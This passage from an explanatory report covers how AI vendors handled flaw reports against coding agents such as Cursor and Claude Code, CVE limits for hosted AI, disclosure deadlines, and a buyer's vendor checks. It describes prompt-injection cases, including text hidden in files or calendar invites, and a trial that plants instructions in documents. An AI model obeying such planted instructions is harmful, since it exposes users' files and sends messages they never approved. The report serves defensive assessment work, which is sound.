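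A second set of findings about coding agents had a better outcome. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, the security company Novee presented attacks on Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex. Each could begin with a single bug report written by a stranger. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, sets out how the companies responded:

| Company | What it did | What customers were left with |
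|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Released several patches and eventually assigned CVE-2026-54316 | An identifier that security tools can look up |
| Google | Scored the flaw 10.0 and changed which folders and settings its agent trusts when it runs unattended | A safer default, but one that can break existing setups |
| OpenAI | Tightened its own projects and documented that an instruction file could contain hostile text | A warning, with customers having to change similar setups themselves |

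Anthropic responded differently to the same kind of attack within a year, so it can't be classed simply as a company that does or doesn't issue CVEs. Several things may explain the change. Novee traced its attacks to the software around the model, where programmers can patch flaws and assign them CVE numbers. The attacks also worked on the companies' own code projects, so the companies were potential victims. The press coverage in April may have had an effect too, though none of the companies has said so.

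Existing procedures worked when engineers could point to faulty code. When the weakness looked like a general property of language models, three large companies paid the researcher but issued no formal warning. This contrast gives some support to both the ordinary and the AI-specific views of security.

Patches weren't always ready even when the fault was in ordinary code. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reported eight flaws across seven coding agents in September, all involving settings files in a project supplied by someone else. Four were unpatched when the article appeared.

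### Cursor

The longest dispute was about a flaw in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent and more than a million daily users. On Windows, if a programmer opened a folder of code prepared by a stranger, Cursor could automatically, and without warning, run a program hidden inside it. The flaw had nothing to do with a model.

*Cursor 0day* gives the account of Mindgard, the security company that found a flaw in Cursor. Mindgard emailed the address in Cursor's security.txt file on 15 December 2025 and got no confirmation. After Mindgard asked publicly for a contact, Cursor's head of security replied that an automated step had failed and invited Mindgard into a private bug bounty on HackerOne. HackerOne closed the new report as out of scope, but reopened it when Mindgard objected, reproduced the flaw and confirmed that Cursor had the details.

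Mindgard says it then heard nothing more. According to It's FOSS's *Cursor AI's Silence on a Critical Flaw Jeopardizes Millions of Users*, Mindgard asked for an update in February, March and April and got no reply. Mindgard published the details on 14 July 2026, when it believed the flaw was still unfixed.

Cursor first said publicly that it was "addressing this". It then gave a fuller and rather different answer in *Addressing the recent Mindgard report*. The company said the flaw was outside its bounty because customers are responsible for deciding which code and tools they bring into the editor. It described the risk as limited, since the flaw affected only Windows and only folders that already contained the hostile program. It said customers who open untrusted code could switch on a setting called Workspace Trust. Cursor admitted that it had failed to answer Mindgard promptly, and took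 responsibility for that.

Mindgard replied in *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* that a company may decide which reports earn a reward, but that this decision doesn't determine whether its customers are safe. It added that Workspace Trust was off by default, and that the restricted mode disabled the AI features people had bought Cursor to use. The makers of several other programming tools had assigned CVEs to the same kind of fault and fixed it.

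Mindgard sells security testing for AI products, so it benefits when an AI vendor looks careless. Its argument is still stronger than Cursor's. Programmers routinely open unfamiliar code to find out whether it is safe, and they can't decide whether to trust that code if the editor never shows them the choice. Cursor also eventually changed its code, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its customers were responsible for the problem.

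Accounts of when Cursor fixed the flaw conflict:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 July | Date on which Cursor had "addressed" the flaw, according to press reports that a customer quoted |
| 14 July | Mindgard publishes, and says the flaw is present in the latest version it tested |
| 17 July | VulnCheck, a security company that can assign CVEs, publishes one for the flaw |
| 28 July | Ofonagoro (2026), in *Cursor Quietly Patches High-Severity Git Vulnerability*, reports a silent fix shortly before Mindgard's publication |
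| August | Cursor adds to its statement that the flaw is fixed and advises customers to use version 3.13.25 or later |

The accounts are compatible if Cursor released a fix on 13 July in a version that Mindgard hadn't yet tested, but customers couldn't have known that at the time. In a thread on Cursor's forum, *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, one customer explained that their security team had suspended the use of Cursor when the news broke. The customer wanted to keep using it but could find no official confirmation that the flaw was fixed. Their own test suggested that it was, although Cursor's statement at the time mentioned only Workspace Trust.

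Staff eventually confirmed in Cursor's *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry* that the editor's behaviour had changed, and promised to work on how they communicate such issues. If Cursor had published a sentence in July giving the fixed version, it would have spared this customer the trouble. The silence also hurt Cursor, because a paying customer stopped using a product that may already have been safe.

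A separate form for AI flaws wouldn't have helped Mindgard, because its report described a well-known kind of software fault and reached the right company on the first day. The failures were an unanswered email, an unsettled dispute over scope, and the lack of a notice. The case shows that a fashionable AI company may not have mastered ordinary security practice.

A report's status is also a poor guide to whether the vendor acted on it. In August, *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* (Mascellino, 2026) described another flaw that let a folder of code run commands before the user had agreed to trust it. Cursor fixed the flaw in three days, then closed the report as "informative", a label that bounty programmes normally use for reports that need no action. A buyer who counted only accepted vulnerabilities would have missed both the flaw and the quick fix.

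### Why CVEs fit hosted AI products badly

CVEs work best for software that customers install, because security tools can scan a company's own computers for the affected versions. A hosted assistant isn't installed on those computers, so the tools can't find it there.

The CVE Program's rules allow CVEs for hosted AI products. Since 2024, they have barred the organisations that assign identifiers from deciding based solely on the type of technology, with cloud services and AI given as examples. To qualify, a weakness must be one that somebody could exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. A prompt injection that extracts email meets that test, but a chatbot inventing a refund policy generally doesn't, even if the mistake is expensive.

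The CVE rules leave vendors a lot of discretion. An organisation should assign a CVE if a vulnerability could cause significant harm, or if anyone besides the vendor has to act or assess the risk. A vendor that fixes a fault on its own servers can argue that its customers have nothing left to do. The customers may disagree, since they might want to check whether anyone took their data before the fix. Large vendors can also assign CVEs for their own products, so the company with the most to lose from a public record usually decides first whether to create one.

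Cursor's case shows that organisations other than the vendor can assign an identifier to a flaw. VulnCheck's *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026) did so three days after Mindgard's publication, and rated the severity 8.7 or 8.8, depending on the version of the scale. But an outsider knows less than the vendor. The record, last updated on 28 July, lists one affected version and no fixed one, so a customer's security software can't use it to work out that version 3.13.25 is safe.

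Another Cursor record shows how a CVE can work for a hosted service. It covers a flaw in Cloud Agent, which runs on Cursor's servers, that could expose a customer's code and keys to a hostile web page. The description published by the security company Rapid7 gives the date Cursor fixed the flaw, 31 March 2026, instead of a version number. A customer can therefore list the sessions it ran before that date, find out which keys those sessions had access to, and replace them.

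A repair date is less useful if the weakness is in the model, because the repair may only make the attack succeed less often. The record would need an entry such as "reduced from 20 to 2 per cent of attempts on 5 May", and the standard format has no field for a success rate. The vendor could put this in the description, but a security tool that needs a yes or no answer couldn't use it.

It's also unclear how many identifiers to assign when a weakness affects several models. The CVE Program generally calls for one for each vulnerability that can be fixed separately. If several products use the same faulty software library, one record for the library can cover them all. But the attack template that worked on nine models in Dziemian and colleagues' competition didn't exploit shared code. Each model company would need to fix its own model, and every vendor that rents one of the models might also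 need to change its product. Nobody could keep an accurate list of the affected products, because vendors don't always disclose which model they use.

EchoLeak, the Claude Code flaw and the Cloud Agent flaw all fitted into CVE records well enough to warn customers. For prompt injection in products, the cases so far don't justify the entirely new system of identifiers that critics sometimes say AI needs. Weaknesses in the models themselves are a harder problem. For those, a dated advisory that explains the remaining risk would probably be more useful to the example firm than an identifier.

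CVE counts are an unreliable way for buyers to compare vendors, because a vendor that quietly pays researchers and fixes flaws on its own servers could have had as many leaks as Microsoft without publishing any CVEs.

### More reports and less time to fix them

Vendors now have to handle far more of these reports, because AI models make it easy to search code for vulnerabilities and even easier to write a convincing report about one that doesn't exist.

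On 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through the bug bounty for its open-source software, which includes the programming language Go. Google explained that automated submissions had risen significantly and that "the vast majority" were not valid (Markovic 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). It will still handle reports it received before that date, and has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

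The freeze is limited in scope. Google has a separate bounty programme for its AI products, and some flaws in open-source code that affect its cloud products may still qualify for a reward elsewhere. Google also still pays people who contribute security improvements to its open-source projects. Paying for improvements is a sensible response to the flood of reports, because a working improvement is harder to fake than a report and saves engineers some work.

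OpenAI went in the opposite direction a month later and raised its security rewards. Higher rewards attract skilled researchers, but they also give people more reason to submit hundreds of automated guesses. Whether this works will depend on how easily OpenAI can reject the bad ones. A company with its own models and a large security team can probably do so easily, but the example firm's vendor may not be able to.

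Valid reports are increasing too. In October, OpenAI proposed a process for critical vulnerabilities in widely used software after spending two months on flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security company Calif found one of the flaws with an OpenAI model, and that Wiz, another company, found it independently. OpenAI expects such discoveries to "increase sharply in the coming months".

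Under OpenAI's proposal, the software's maintainers confirm the flaw, prepare a fix and use AI models to look for ways around the fix. They then give early warning to organisations that need time to protect others, such as hosting companies. They tell governments next, then a wider group of operators, and the public gets guidance once the patch is out. The maintainers make the final decision on who gets early warning. OpenAI designed this process for ordinary software, but someone must also decide whom to tell first when a model that hundreds of vendors rent has a weakness. The example firm's vendor would have a good claim to early notice, because it could switch off a messaging tool before attackers learned of the problem.

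When two teams find the same flaw within weeks, it's risky to assume that an attacker won't find it as well. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives this as the main reason for shortening the deadlines on flaws that Anthropic finds in other organisations' software. The new deadlines apply to reports it sends from 1 January 2027:

| Stage | Old limit | New limit |
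|---|---|---|
| Publishing a high or critical vulnerability | 90 days | 30 days |
| Publishing any other vulnerability | 90 days | 45 days |
| Asking an outside coordinator for help if nobody replies | 30 days | 15 days |
| Releasing full technical details once a patch is available | 45 days | 30 days |
| Publishing a vulnerability that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |

Suppose the chance of rediscovery, meaning that somebody else finds the same flaw, is 5 per cent each month. Over three months, the chance is about 14 per cent, and a researcher may reasonably decide to wait. If the monthly chance rises to 20 per cent, the three-month chance is about 49 per cent. A 30-day deadline would limit it to 20 per cent, provided the vendor has a fix by then. Anthropic says that rediscovery is becoming more common but hasn't said how common it is, so outsiders can't judge whether 30 days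 is the right deadline.

A shorter deadline helps customers only if maintainers can meet it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that by late November Anthropic had identified 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and confirmed patches for 629, or about 12 per cent. Some of the rest may be recent, and some maintainers may have fixed theirs without telling Anthropic. Even so, many projects seem unable to keep up. Zorz's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) notes that a number of serious flaws have already passed the old 90-day deadline, which was three times as long as the new one. Their maintainers now have a final 30 days before Anthropic publishes the flaws.

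Anthropic includes a suggested patch in its reports where it can, and agrees a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports. It will also negotiate more time for software that is hard to update, such as systems in critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to an internet standard. The new deadlines don't cover findings that no human has reviewed.

Other companies haven't adopted the same approach. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) left its deadlines for other companies open-ended by default, because it expected AI to find more complex bugs that took longer to fix. OpenAI reserved the right to publish if that was in the public interest. By October 2026 it was asking maintainers and researchers how long the deadlines should be. Both companies are reacting to the same improvement in AI, but Anthropic's new policy gives more weight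 to the risk of waiting than OpenAI's 2025 policy did, and less to the time that good repairs take.

Short deadlines will be awkward for vendors of AI products. Microsoft took about four months to close EchoLeak, so a 30-day limit would have exposed the method long before the repair was finished. A vendor can update a hosted service for every customer in an afternoon, but it often takes much longer to find a change that fixes a prompt injection without removing something customers use. A vendor facing such a deadline may have to switch off the affected feature until it is repaired, which is another reason for the example firm to want that promise in its contract.

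Anthropic's new deadlines apply to the organisations that receive its reports, but not to Anthropic when someone reports a flaw in Claude. For those reports, Anthropic still promises in its policy only to deal with vulnerabilities promptly.

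## What a buyer can check without access to the model

Researchers have written a lot about how the largest AI companies handle reports, but probably little or nothing about the smaller vendor that the example firm is considering, so the firm has to find out for itself how that vendor behaves. It can do much of this with a web browser, a short list of questions and a trial account. If it starts with the checks that take the least time and money, it can reject a bad vendor early.

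### Public traces

A buyer can find out in an afternoon whether an outsider could report a flaw to the vendor. The quickest check is the security.txt file on the vendor's website. The standard for these files requires a contact and an expiry date, and a vendor can add links to its disclosure policy, an encryption key and a page thanking past researchers. If the expiry date has passed, the vendor has not kept the file up to date.

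A security.txt file is only weak evidence of a working programme, because anyone can publish one in a few minutes. *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities* (Neef, Schlunke and Hennig, 2025) found that the proportion of companies in Germany's 40-company main share index with a disclosure programme rose from 50 per cent in 2023 to over 90 per cent in January 2025, and that 25 companies added a security.txt file. Some companies said new EU laws had prompted them. The paper also cites earlier work which found that the people behind a published security contact can still be hard to reach.

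If there is no file, the buyer can search for a reporting channel where Piao and colleagues did: the reporting platforms HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Huntr, the web, and the vendor's own site. A vendor with no channel in any of them has skipped one of the cheapest parts of a security programme. Piao and colleagues suggest that many AI vendors lack one because they are young companies that put growth first.

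The firm should then read the policy to see whether it covers the assistant by name, accepts reports of prompt injection, and protects researchers who test the assistant's behaviour. Many policies are vague on these points. According to research that Neef and colleagues cite, disclosure policies contain many legal references but little about which reports the company will reject. The Internet Archive, which keeps old copies of web pages, often has earlier versions of a policy, so a buyer can check whether a vendor narrowed its policy soon after an embarrassing report. Piao and colleagues used the archive to trace 205 changes to what 48 vendors wrote about AI.

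Next, the firm can search for the product's name in the CVE database, the vendor's advisories and release notes, and researchers' blogs. For each flaw, it should record when the researcher reported it, when the vendor fixed it, when customers heard about it, and what the vendor told them to do. Advisories often give only the publication date, but researchers usually publish a full timeline. The firm should also read the vendor's reply, since the two sides may disagree about basic facts, as Mindgard and Cursor did. An average repair time means little with only two or three cases, so the firm will learn more from whether the vendor answered, warned its customers and checked that the repair worked.

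Many small vendors will have no advisories at all. Their products may be secure, but there are other explanations:

- No researcher has looked at the product.
- The vendor repairs flaws on its own servers and tells nobody.
- Researchers found flaws but signed agreements not to discuss them.

A lack of advisories is only weak evidence that a small vendor is sound. Suppose the firm thinks a vendor is equally likely to be sound or careless, and that 95 per cent of sound small vendors have no advisories. Suppose 85 per cent of careless ones have none either, because so few people examine their products. Finding no advisories then raises the chance that the vendor is sound from 50 per cent to only 53 per cent. A few clear advisories can be more reassuring, because they show that somebody examined the product and that the vendor responded and told customers the truth.

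### What the standard questionnaires cover

The cheapest document to get is a security questionnaire that the vendor has already filled in. Three standard ones now cover AI.

The Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit (HECVAT) is a free workbook that American universities use. Version 4 came out in February 2025 with 321 questions, 32 of them on AI, according to SaltyCloud's *HECVAT 4.0* (2025). The AI questions apply if the product has AI features or will have them within 12 months. They cover whether the vendor uses customers' text to train models, whether it can switch AI features off quickly, what it logs, and how it handles risks from the company that supplies its model. For language models, they also cover limits on the model's privileges and tools, and human approval of sensitive actions. A vendor that answers "no" has to explain what it does instead.

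The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes the Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (CAIQ). The AI version, *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026), pairs each question with a control that the vendor should have, and has a section for the vendor to justify its answers and provide evidence. The Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire (SIG) has more than 600 questions. GLACIS (2026), a company that publishes its own AI questionnaire, reports that SIG added a section on AI risk in 2024.

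These questionnaires sensibly cover the basics, but the AI topics SaltyCloud lists mostly concern whether a control exists. A vendor could describe its input filter accurately without revealing how often attacks get past it. The answers also go out of date. EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT 4* (2025) explains that a vendor needs to complete the workbook only once a year and can send the same copy to every institution. This saves vendors much repetition, but an assistant's model may change several times in a year. The firm should check the date on the questionnaire and ask what has changed since.

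### How far the answers match reality

Professional vendor assessors have little faith in questionnaires. In RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute's *State of Third-Party Risk Management 2020* (2020), a survey of 154 assessors, 81 per cent reported that at least three-quarters of their vendors passed with no exceptions. But only 34 per cent believed the answers, and 14 per cent were highly confident that vendors met the requirements. In RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute's *2024 State of Third-Party Risk Management* (2024), which had 112 respondents, 4 per cent were highly confident that the answers matched reality.

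The two surveys don't prove that trust collapsed, because assessors can believe an answer without being highly confident in it. RiskRecon also sells security ratings, which compete with questionnaires. More importantly, the surveys measured what assessors think of the answers, and nobody checked whether the answers were true.

American defence contractors score themselves against 110 security controls, on a scale from −203 to 110, and the government occasionally repeats the assessment. Foley's *DOJ’s LOGZONE Settlement Highlights FCA Risk in Cybersecurity Compliance Representations* says that a contractor called LOGZONE reported a score of 110, and a government assessment gave it −170. LOGZONE agreed to pay $507,144 to settle the case, according to the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims Act*. In March 2025, another contractor, MORSECORP,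 agreed to pay $4.6 million. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* says that an outside assessor had given MORSECORP a lower score than the one it had reported, and that MORSECORP allegedly failed to correct the reported score promptly.

Prosecutors pursue the worst cases, and neither company was selling AI, so these examples show how wrong a self-assessment can be but not how often one is wrong. A survey of 302 defence contractors in May 2026 suggests that milder doubts about self-assessments are common. The average self-assessed score rose from 33 to 51 in a year, but the share of contractors who were very or extremely confident in their own score's accuracy fell from 89 to 65 per cent (Infosecurity Magazine, *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, 2026). In July the government suspended a plan to have independent assessors check the scores.

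Vendors can give false answers without being dishonest. In Forrester's *The Third-Party Risk Questionnaire Equation Doesn’t Add Up*, a former security chief recalls that sales, procurement or legal staff often controlled the final response and rejected reasonable corrections because they wanted it finished. Interviews with Danish companies for *No Silver Bullet* (2025) point to another cause, the large amount of time suppliers spend answering similar but not identical questions from different clients.

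Buyers rarely have time to check what vendors tell them. A participant in *Trust, Because You Can't Verify* (2024), a study of how universities buy educational technology, said the security team was too small to verify everything vendors told it. ProcessUnity's *State of Third-Party Risk Assessments 2026* (2026) surveyed 1,465 people who work on these assessments. Sixty-three per cent said that one assessment took their team more than 40 hours, and 51 per cent didn't measure whether their assessments worked. Even among organisations with 10,000 employees or fewer, 55 per cent said an assessment took more than four months. ProcessUnity sells software to speed up assessments, but the delay is a real problem for buyers of AI products, because a vendor may be running a different model four months after it fills in a questionnaire.

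### Ten questions about things that happened

Some questions are useless even if the vendor answers honestly. The sample list in *Revamping Third Party Vendor Assessments for the Age of Large Language Models* (Schwenger, 2024) has many yes-or-no items, including whether the vendor follows "security best practices", to which almost any vendor can say yes. The list also includes requests for documents to support some of the answers, and those documents would be more useful to a buyer than the answers themselves.

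A buyer will learn more by asking about particular events, because a vendor without a real testing programme has none to describe. Purdue University's *AI Use Case Vendor Questionnaire* (2026) takes this approach and gives a weak and a strong sample answer to every question. In the weak answer on safety testing, the vendor relies on the model's built-in safety features. In the strong one, staff tried to trick a chatbot into revealing confidential salaries, succeeded 2 times out of 10, and changed the chatbot's standing instructions before release.

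Even this strong answer leaves out the retest. The vendor should say how many times it repeated the attack and whether anything other than the model's instructions protects the salary file.

The sample answers about the office assistant below are invented. If possible, the firm should ask the vendor's engineers, rather than its sales staff, these questions in a call.

| Question | Weak answer | Strong answer |
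|---|---|---|
| Which models can answer our requests, and which versions did you test? | We use leading models from trusted providers. | One main model and one fallback, both on dated versions. We tested both in October and have changed our instructions once since then. |
| What was the last serious flaw anyone found in this assistant? | We have never had a serious vulnerability. | In August a tester used a calendar invitation to make it put text from a private file into a web link. |
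| How long did the repair take, and what protected customers meanwhile? | We fix everything promptly, according to severity. | It took 19 days. We switched off links in replies on the second day. |
| What did you retest, and how many times? | Our engineers confirmed the fix and closed the ticket. | The attack had worked on 12 of 100 tries. After the repair it failed 500 times, and so did 40 reworded versions. |
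| Who tested the assistant, for how long and with what access? | We do continuous AI-powered red teaming. | Two outside testers had 15 days, our source code and our filter settings, and wrote new attacks for this product. |
| Which attacks still work? | Our guardrails block prompt injection. | Hidden text in attachments still distorts about 1 summary in 200. It can't send a message without approval. |
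| What would we see if a stranger's email took over our assistant? | We have enterprise-grade monitoring. | Here is a log from a test, which shows the email, the tool call and the alert. You can export the same records. |
| What happened the last time you changed the model? | Customers automatically get the latest improvements. | The new version failed 9 of our 600 saved attacks in May, so we delayed it for three weeks. |
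| How many outside reports did you get last year, and which took longest? | We take every report seriously. | We got 61, of which 9 were valid. The slowest took 94 days because the model company had to make a change. |
| Who can switch off a dangerous feature at night, and when did they last do it? | Our support team is available at all hours. | The engineer on call can. It took 22 minutes in our June drill. |

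A vendor could invent all of the strong answers, so the buyer should ask to see some of the records behind them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) advises auditors to get a complete list of models, check it against other records, choose a sample themselves, and look at repair tickets, change approvals and retests. A buyer can do a small version of this in an hour by asking for a list of the past year's findings with the details removed, picking two, and having the vendor show the tickets on a shared screen. The buyer should choose the findings because the vendor would pick the ones that show its best work.

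The firm should also decide in advance how to treat answers without evidence. The ACLU's *Generative AI Vendor Questionnaire* (2025) has vendors state what evidence exists for each response. The SANS Institute's *How mature is your AI security posture?* (2026), a five-stage self-assessment, limits any claim not backed by a document, policy or measurement to stage 2. The firm could apply the same limit to its vendor's answers.

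A vendor shouldn't describe an unrepaired flaw to every prospective customer, but it can discuss one it has repaired. A young company may have to say that outside testers haven't examined its product yet. Giving a date, budget and scope for the first test is then a better answer than a confident generality. Purdue University likewise accepts a planned approach where no formal procedure exists. The contract should make the vendor's written answers binding. A private buyer needs such a term because the law applied to LOGZONE protects only the government.

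### A trial with invented data

A trial takes more work, perhaps a week of one person's time. The firm needs written permission from the vendor and the model company, as it would for hired testers. It then sets up a separate test account with two or three imaginary employees, who have different permissions, and a few hundred realistic but invented emails and contracts. Each confidential document contains a unique phrase that staff can later search for in replies, messages and logs. The firm plays the part of the stranger from an external mailbox that it controls.

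The most reliable results come from controls that depend on ordinary code. The firm should check that:

- an employee can't get the assistant to reveal a document they have no right to open;
- a document disappears from the assistant's answers soon after an administrator removes access to it;
- the assistant can't send a message without approval when the settings require approval;
- revoking the assistant's access stops scheduled tasks too;
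- the exported logs show every action that the testers took.

A few attempts at each action are usually enough, because this kind of code either blocks it or doesn't. Testers should still ask for the forbidden document in several ways, since the assistant may refuse to open the file but quote its text from a stored search index.

The testers can then plant a harmless instruction. An invented document about office parking could include a sentence asking whoever summarises it to finish with a particular nonsense word. A tester acting as an imaginary employee then asks for a summary. If the summary ends with that word, the assistant has followed an instruction from a document it was only supposed to read. This isn't a security breach in itself, and some models might reasonably treat the sentence as a formatting request. The testers should therefore also plant a request to send a harmless phrase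 to the firm's outside mailbox, and check whether the assistant tries to send it and whether the approval step stops it. If the assistant follows neither instruction, the firm has learned only that the assistant ignores obvious instructions.

The test emails can also include bait like Dragos's, such as unique web addresses and fake passwords. If one of the addresses is opened, the firm should ask the vendor for an explanation before assuming misuse, because security software often opens links to check them. An attempt to use a fake password rarely has an innocent explanation.

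If the trial turns up a real flaw, the buyer should report it through the vendor's public reporting channel, without copying in the salesperson. The buyer should record how long a person took to reply, whether the vendor reproduced the flaw, what it decided and when it fixed the flaw. Automatic acknowledgements don't count as replies. The quality of the reply also matters, because an engineer who asks which account and version the testers used is trying to reproduce the problem.

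If the firm doesn't find a flaw, it could report a smaller fault, such as an expired security.txt file or a broken link in the disclosure policy. It shouldn't invent a flaw, because vendors already receive too many false reports and a fake one would take time away from real ones. Neef and colleagues found that many security contacts accept only vulnerability reports, so a general question is a poor substitute. One quick reply proves only that somebody reads the mailbox, and the vendor may have replied quickly because it recognised the name of a prospective customer. But a report that gets no answer in a month is a serious warning, because the firm would depend on the same channel after signing.

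### What a clean trial proves

If the testers try 300 planted instructions and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be above zero. A short calculation gives a plausible upper limit.

For n independent tries with success rate p, the chance that all of them fail is again (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which a completely clean trial would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

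(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

With 300 clean tries, the limit is 3/300, or 1 per cent. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The exact limits for other numbers of tries are:

| Tries, all of which failed | Upper limit on the success rate per try |
|---|---|
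| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A rate of 1 per cent would be far too high for the example firm, because an attacker who sent one email to each of its 2,000 employees could expect about 20 successes. If the true rate were exactly at the limit, an attacker who made as many tries as the testers would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

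The limit also holds only if the tries are independent, so each should start in a new session with the assistant's memory cleared. Varying the texts matters even more. Suppose the 300 tries consisted of ten different texts, each repeated 30 times. If any given text either always works or never works, the testers have in effect made only ten tries, and the upper limit on the share of such texts that work rises from 1 per cent to 26 per cent.

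However many tries like these the firm makes, the results can't set an upper limit on a skilled attacker's success rate. The calculation treats the testers' texts as a random sample of the texts the assistant will face, but attackers don't choose their wording at random. They look for whatever works, learn from each failure and need to find only one good method. Nasr and colleagues used this approach to beat most of the defences they tested. If every attack by the firm's IT staff fails, that is evidence only about crude attacks and old methods. To learn about better attackers, the firm has to rely on the vendor's adaptive tests or hire someone to run new ones.

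A successful attack is much more informative than a failed one. If one planted instruction makes the product send a message without approval, that proves the attack route exists, even if 299 other instructions failed.

### What each claim is worth

The firm can summarise its findings by listing the vendor's main claims, the evidence for each, and how that evidence could be misleading.

| Vendor's claim | Evidence the firm can get | What could fake it | What stays unknowable from outside |
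|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can report flaws to us | A clear policy and a reply to a real report | Automatic replies, or special treatment for a likely customer | How the vendor treats reporters who aren't buying anything |
| We repair serious flaws quickly | Advisories, researchers' timelines and repair tickets that the firm picks | A list of findings that omits the slow repairs | Flaws that the vendor never recorded |
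| Our assistant resists prompt injection | Results of adaptive tests, with versions and numbers of tries, and the firm's own trial | An old list of attacks, or tests of a different configuration | The success rate of a skilled attacker who targets the firm |
| It opens only the files an employee may see | A trial with accounts that have different permissions | A test account with simpler settings than the real one | Faults that appear only in a large and untidy file system |
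| Nobody else reads your data | Contract terms, a list of suppliers, and bait | Careful wording that covers the vendor but not its suppliers | What staff or intruders at those suppliers have read |
| Independent auditors have checked us | The full report, its scope and the auditor's record | Copied conclusions, as critics alleged in the Delve affair | Whether the auditor really examined the evidence |
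| We have had no breaches | A written statement in the contract and a search of news and official notices | A narrow definition of "breach" | Breaches that nobody noticed |
| We test every new model before using it | Dated results from the last change, including failures | A test so easy that every model passes | Changes that the model company makes without telling the vendor |

The firm can find out a fair amount about how the vendor behaves and whether its ordinary controls work, but the firm can't measure resistance to a determined attacker or discover hidden incidents. An auditor with access to logs and incident records could help find the hidden incidents, provided the auditor examines those records. If the vendor has been audited, the firm should check that the audit included AI risks, as the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* recommends.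 To guard against a determined attacker, the firm has to limit what the assistant can do.

### When to stop, and when to check again

Before the trial starts, the firm should write down what would make it stop and name somebody with the authority to stop it. Staff get attached to a product once they have used it, and a contract makes leaving even harder. In RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute's 2024 survey, 49 per cent of the teams that assess vendors could block a new vendor over security concerns, but only 28 per cent could end an existing contract.

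For the office assistant, any of these should end the purchase:

- Nobody answers the security contact after two attempts and a request through the salesperson.
- The vendor can't name the models that may handle the firm's requests, or say when it last tested them.
- The vendor refuses to show detailed test results and also refuses to permit a trial.
- The assistant reveals a document that an employee has no right to open, and the vendor can't repair the fault and pass a retest.
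- Administrators can't turn off automatic sending or revoke the assistant's access.
- The vendor knowingly gave a false answer to one of the ten questions.

If the assistant follows an instruction the buyer has planted as a test, that alone shouldn't rule out the product, because a rival might well fail the same test if the buyer tried a little harder. It is better to reduce the assistant's permissions until the same instruction can do no harm. The lack of a bug bounty or published advisories is a reason to ask the vendor more questions, but not enough to reject the product.

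The results of all these checks apply only to the product as it was on the day. A requirement from HITRUST has organisations test an AI system before they deploy a new model, before major changes to the infrastructure behind it, and at least once a year. The firm can follow a similar rule, repeating only the checks that a change affects:

| What has changed | What the firm repeats |
|---|---|
| The main model or a fallback model | All the planted instructions, and the questions about versions and retests |
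| A new tool, a new connection or wider permissions | The permission checks, and new planted instructions that try to use the added ability |
| An incident or advisory at the vendor or one of its suppliers | A search of the firm's own logs, and a test of the affected feature |
| Nothing, for a year | The public search, the ten questions and the full trial |

Saved test documents make these tests easy to repeat, but small differences in the results may be due to chance. Suppose none of 300 planted instructions worked before a change of model and two worked after it. If the true success rate hadn't changed, there would still be a one in four chance that both successes came in the later run. If five worked after the change and none before, that chance would be about 3 per cent, so the new model is probably easier to attack. The firm should investigate even a single success if it led to an unapproved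 message.

All this depends on the firm knowing that the model has changed, so it needs notice from the vendor and someone to read the release notes. It shouldn't rely on asking the assistant, because models often give wrong answers about which version they are. In Purdue University's example of a strong answer, the organisation keeps its current version until the new model passes the organisation's own tests. Customers of a hosted assistant can rarely do that, but the example firm can switch off automatic sending from the day of the change until the tests are finished.

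## Whether testing and disclosure programmes reduce incidents

The example firm can check whether its vendor tests the assistant, answers reports and fixes the flaws people find. The firm cares because it expects these practices to reduce stolen files and unintended messages. Researchers have tried to measure whether security work has that effect, mostly for ordinary software and company networks. Their results are mixed, partly because nobody can directly count attacks that didn't happen.

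### How a programme could prevent an incident

A testing or disclosure programme prevents an attack only if four things happen:

1. Somebody finds a flaw that the vendor's staff would otherwise have missed or found too late.
2. The vendor fixes it.
3. The fix reaches customers.
4. An attack that would have used the flaw fails, and the attacker doesn't get in another way.

Most flaws that a programme finds would never have led to an incident, because attackers use only a small share of flaws. Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, cite an estimate of around 5 per cent. At that rate, if a programme finds 100 flaws and the vendor fixes 80, attackers would have used about four of those 80. If the vendor's own staff would have found two of the four in time anyway, the programme has blocked attacks through only two flaws, although the vendor can truthfully advertise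 100 findings. The programme may still be well worth the money if either of those two flaws would have exposed every customer's email.

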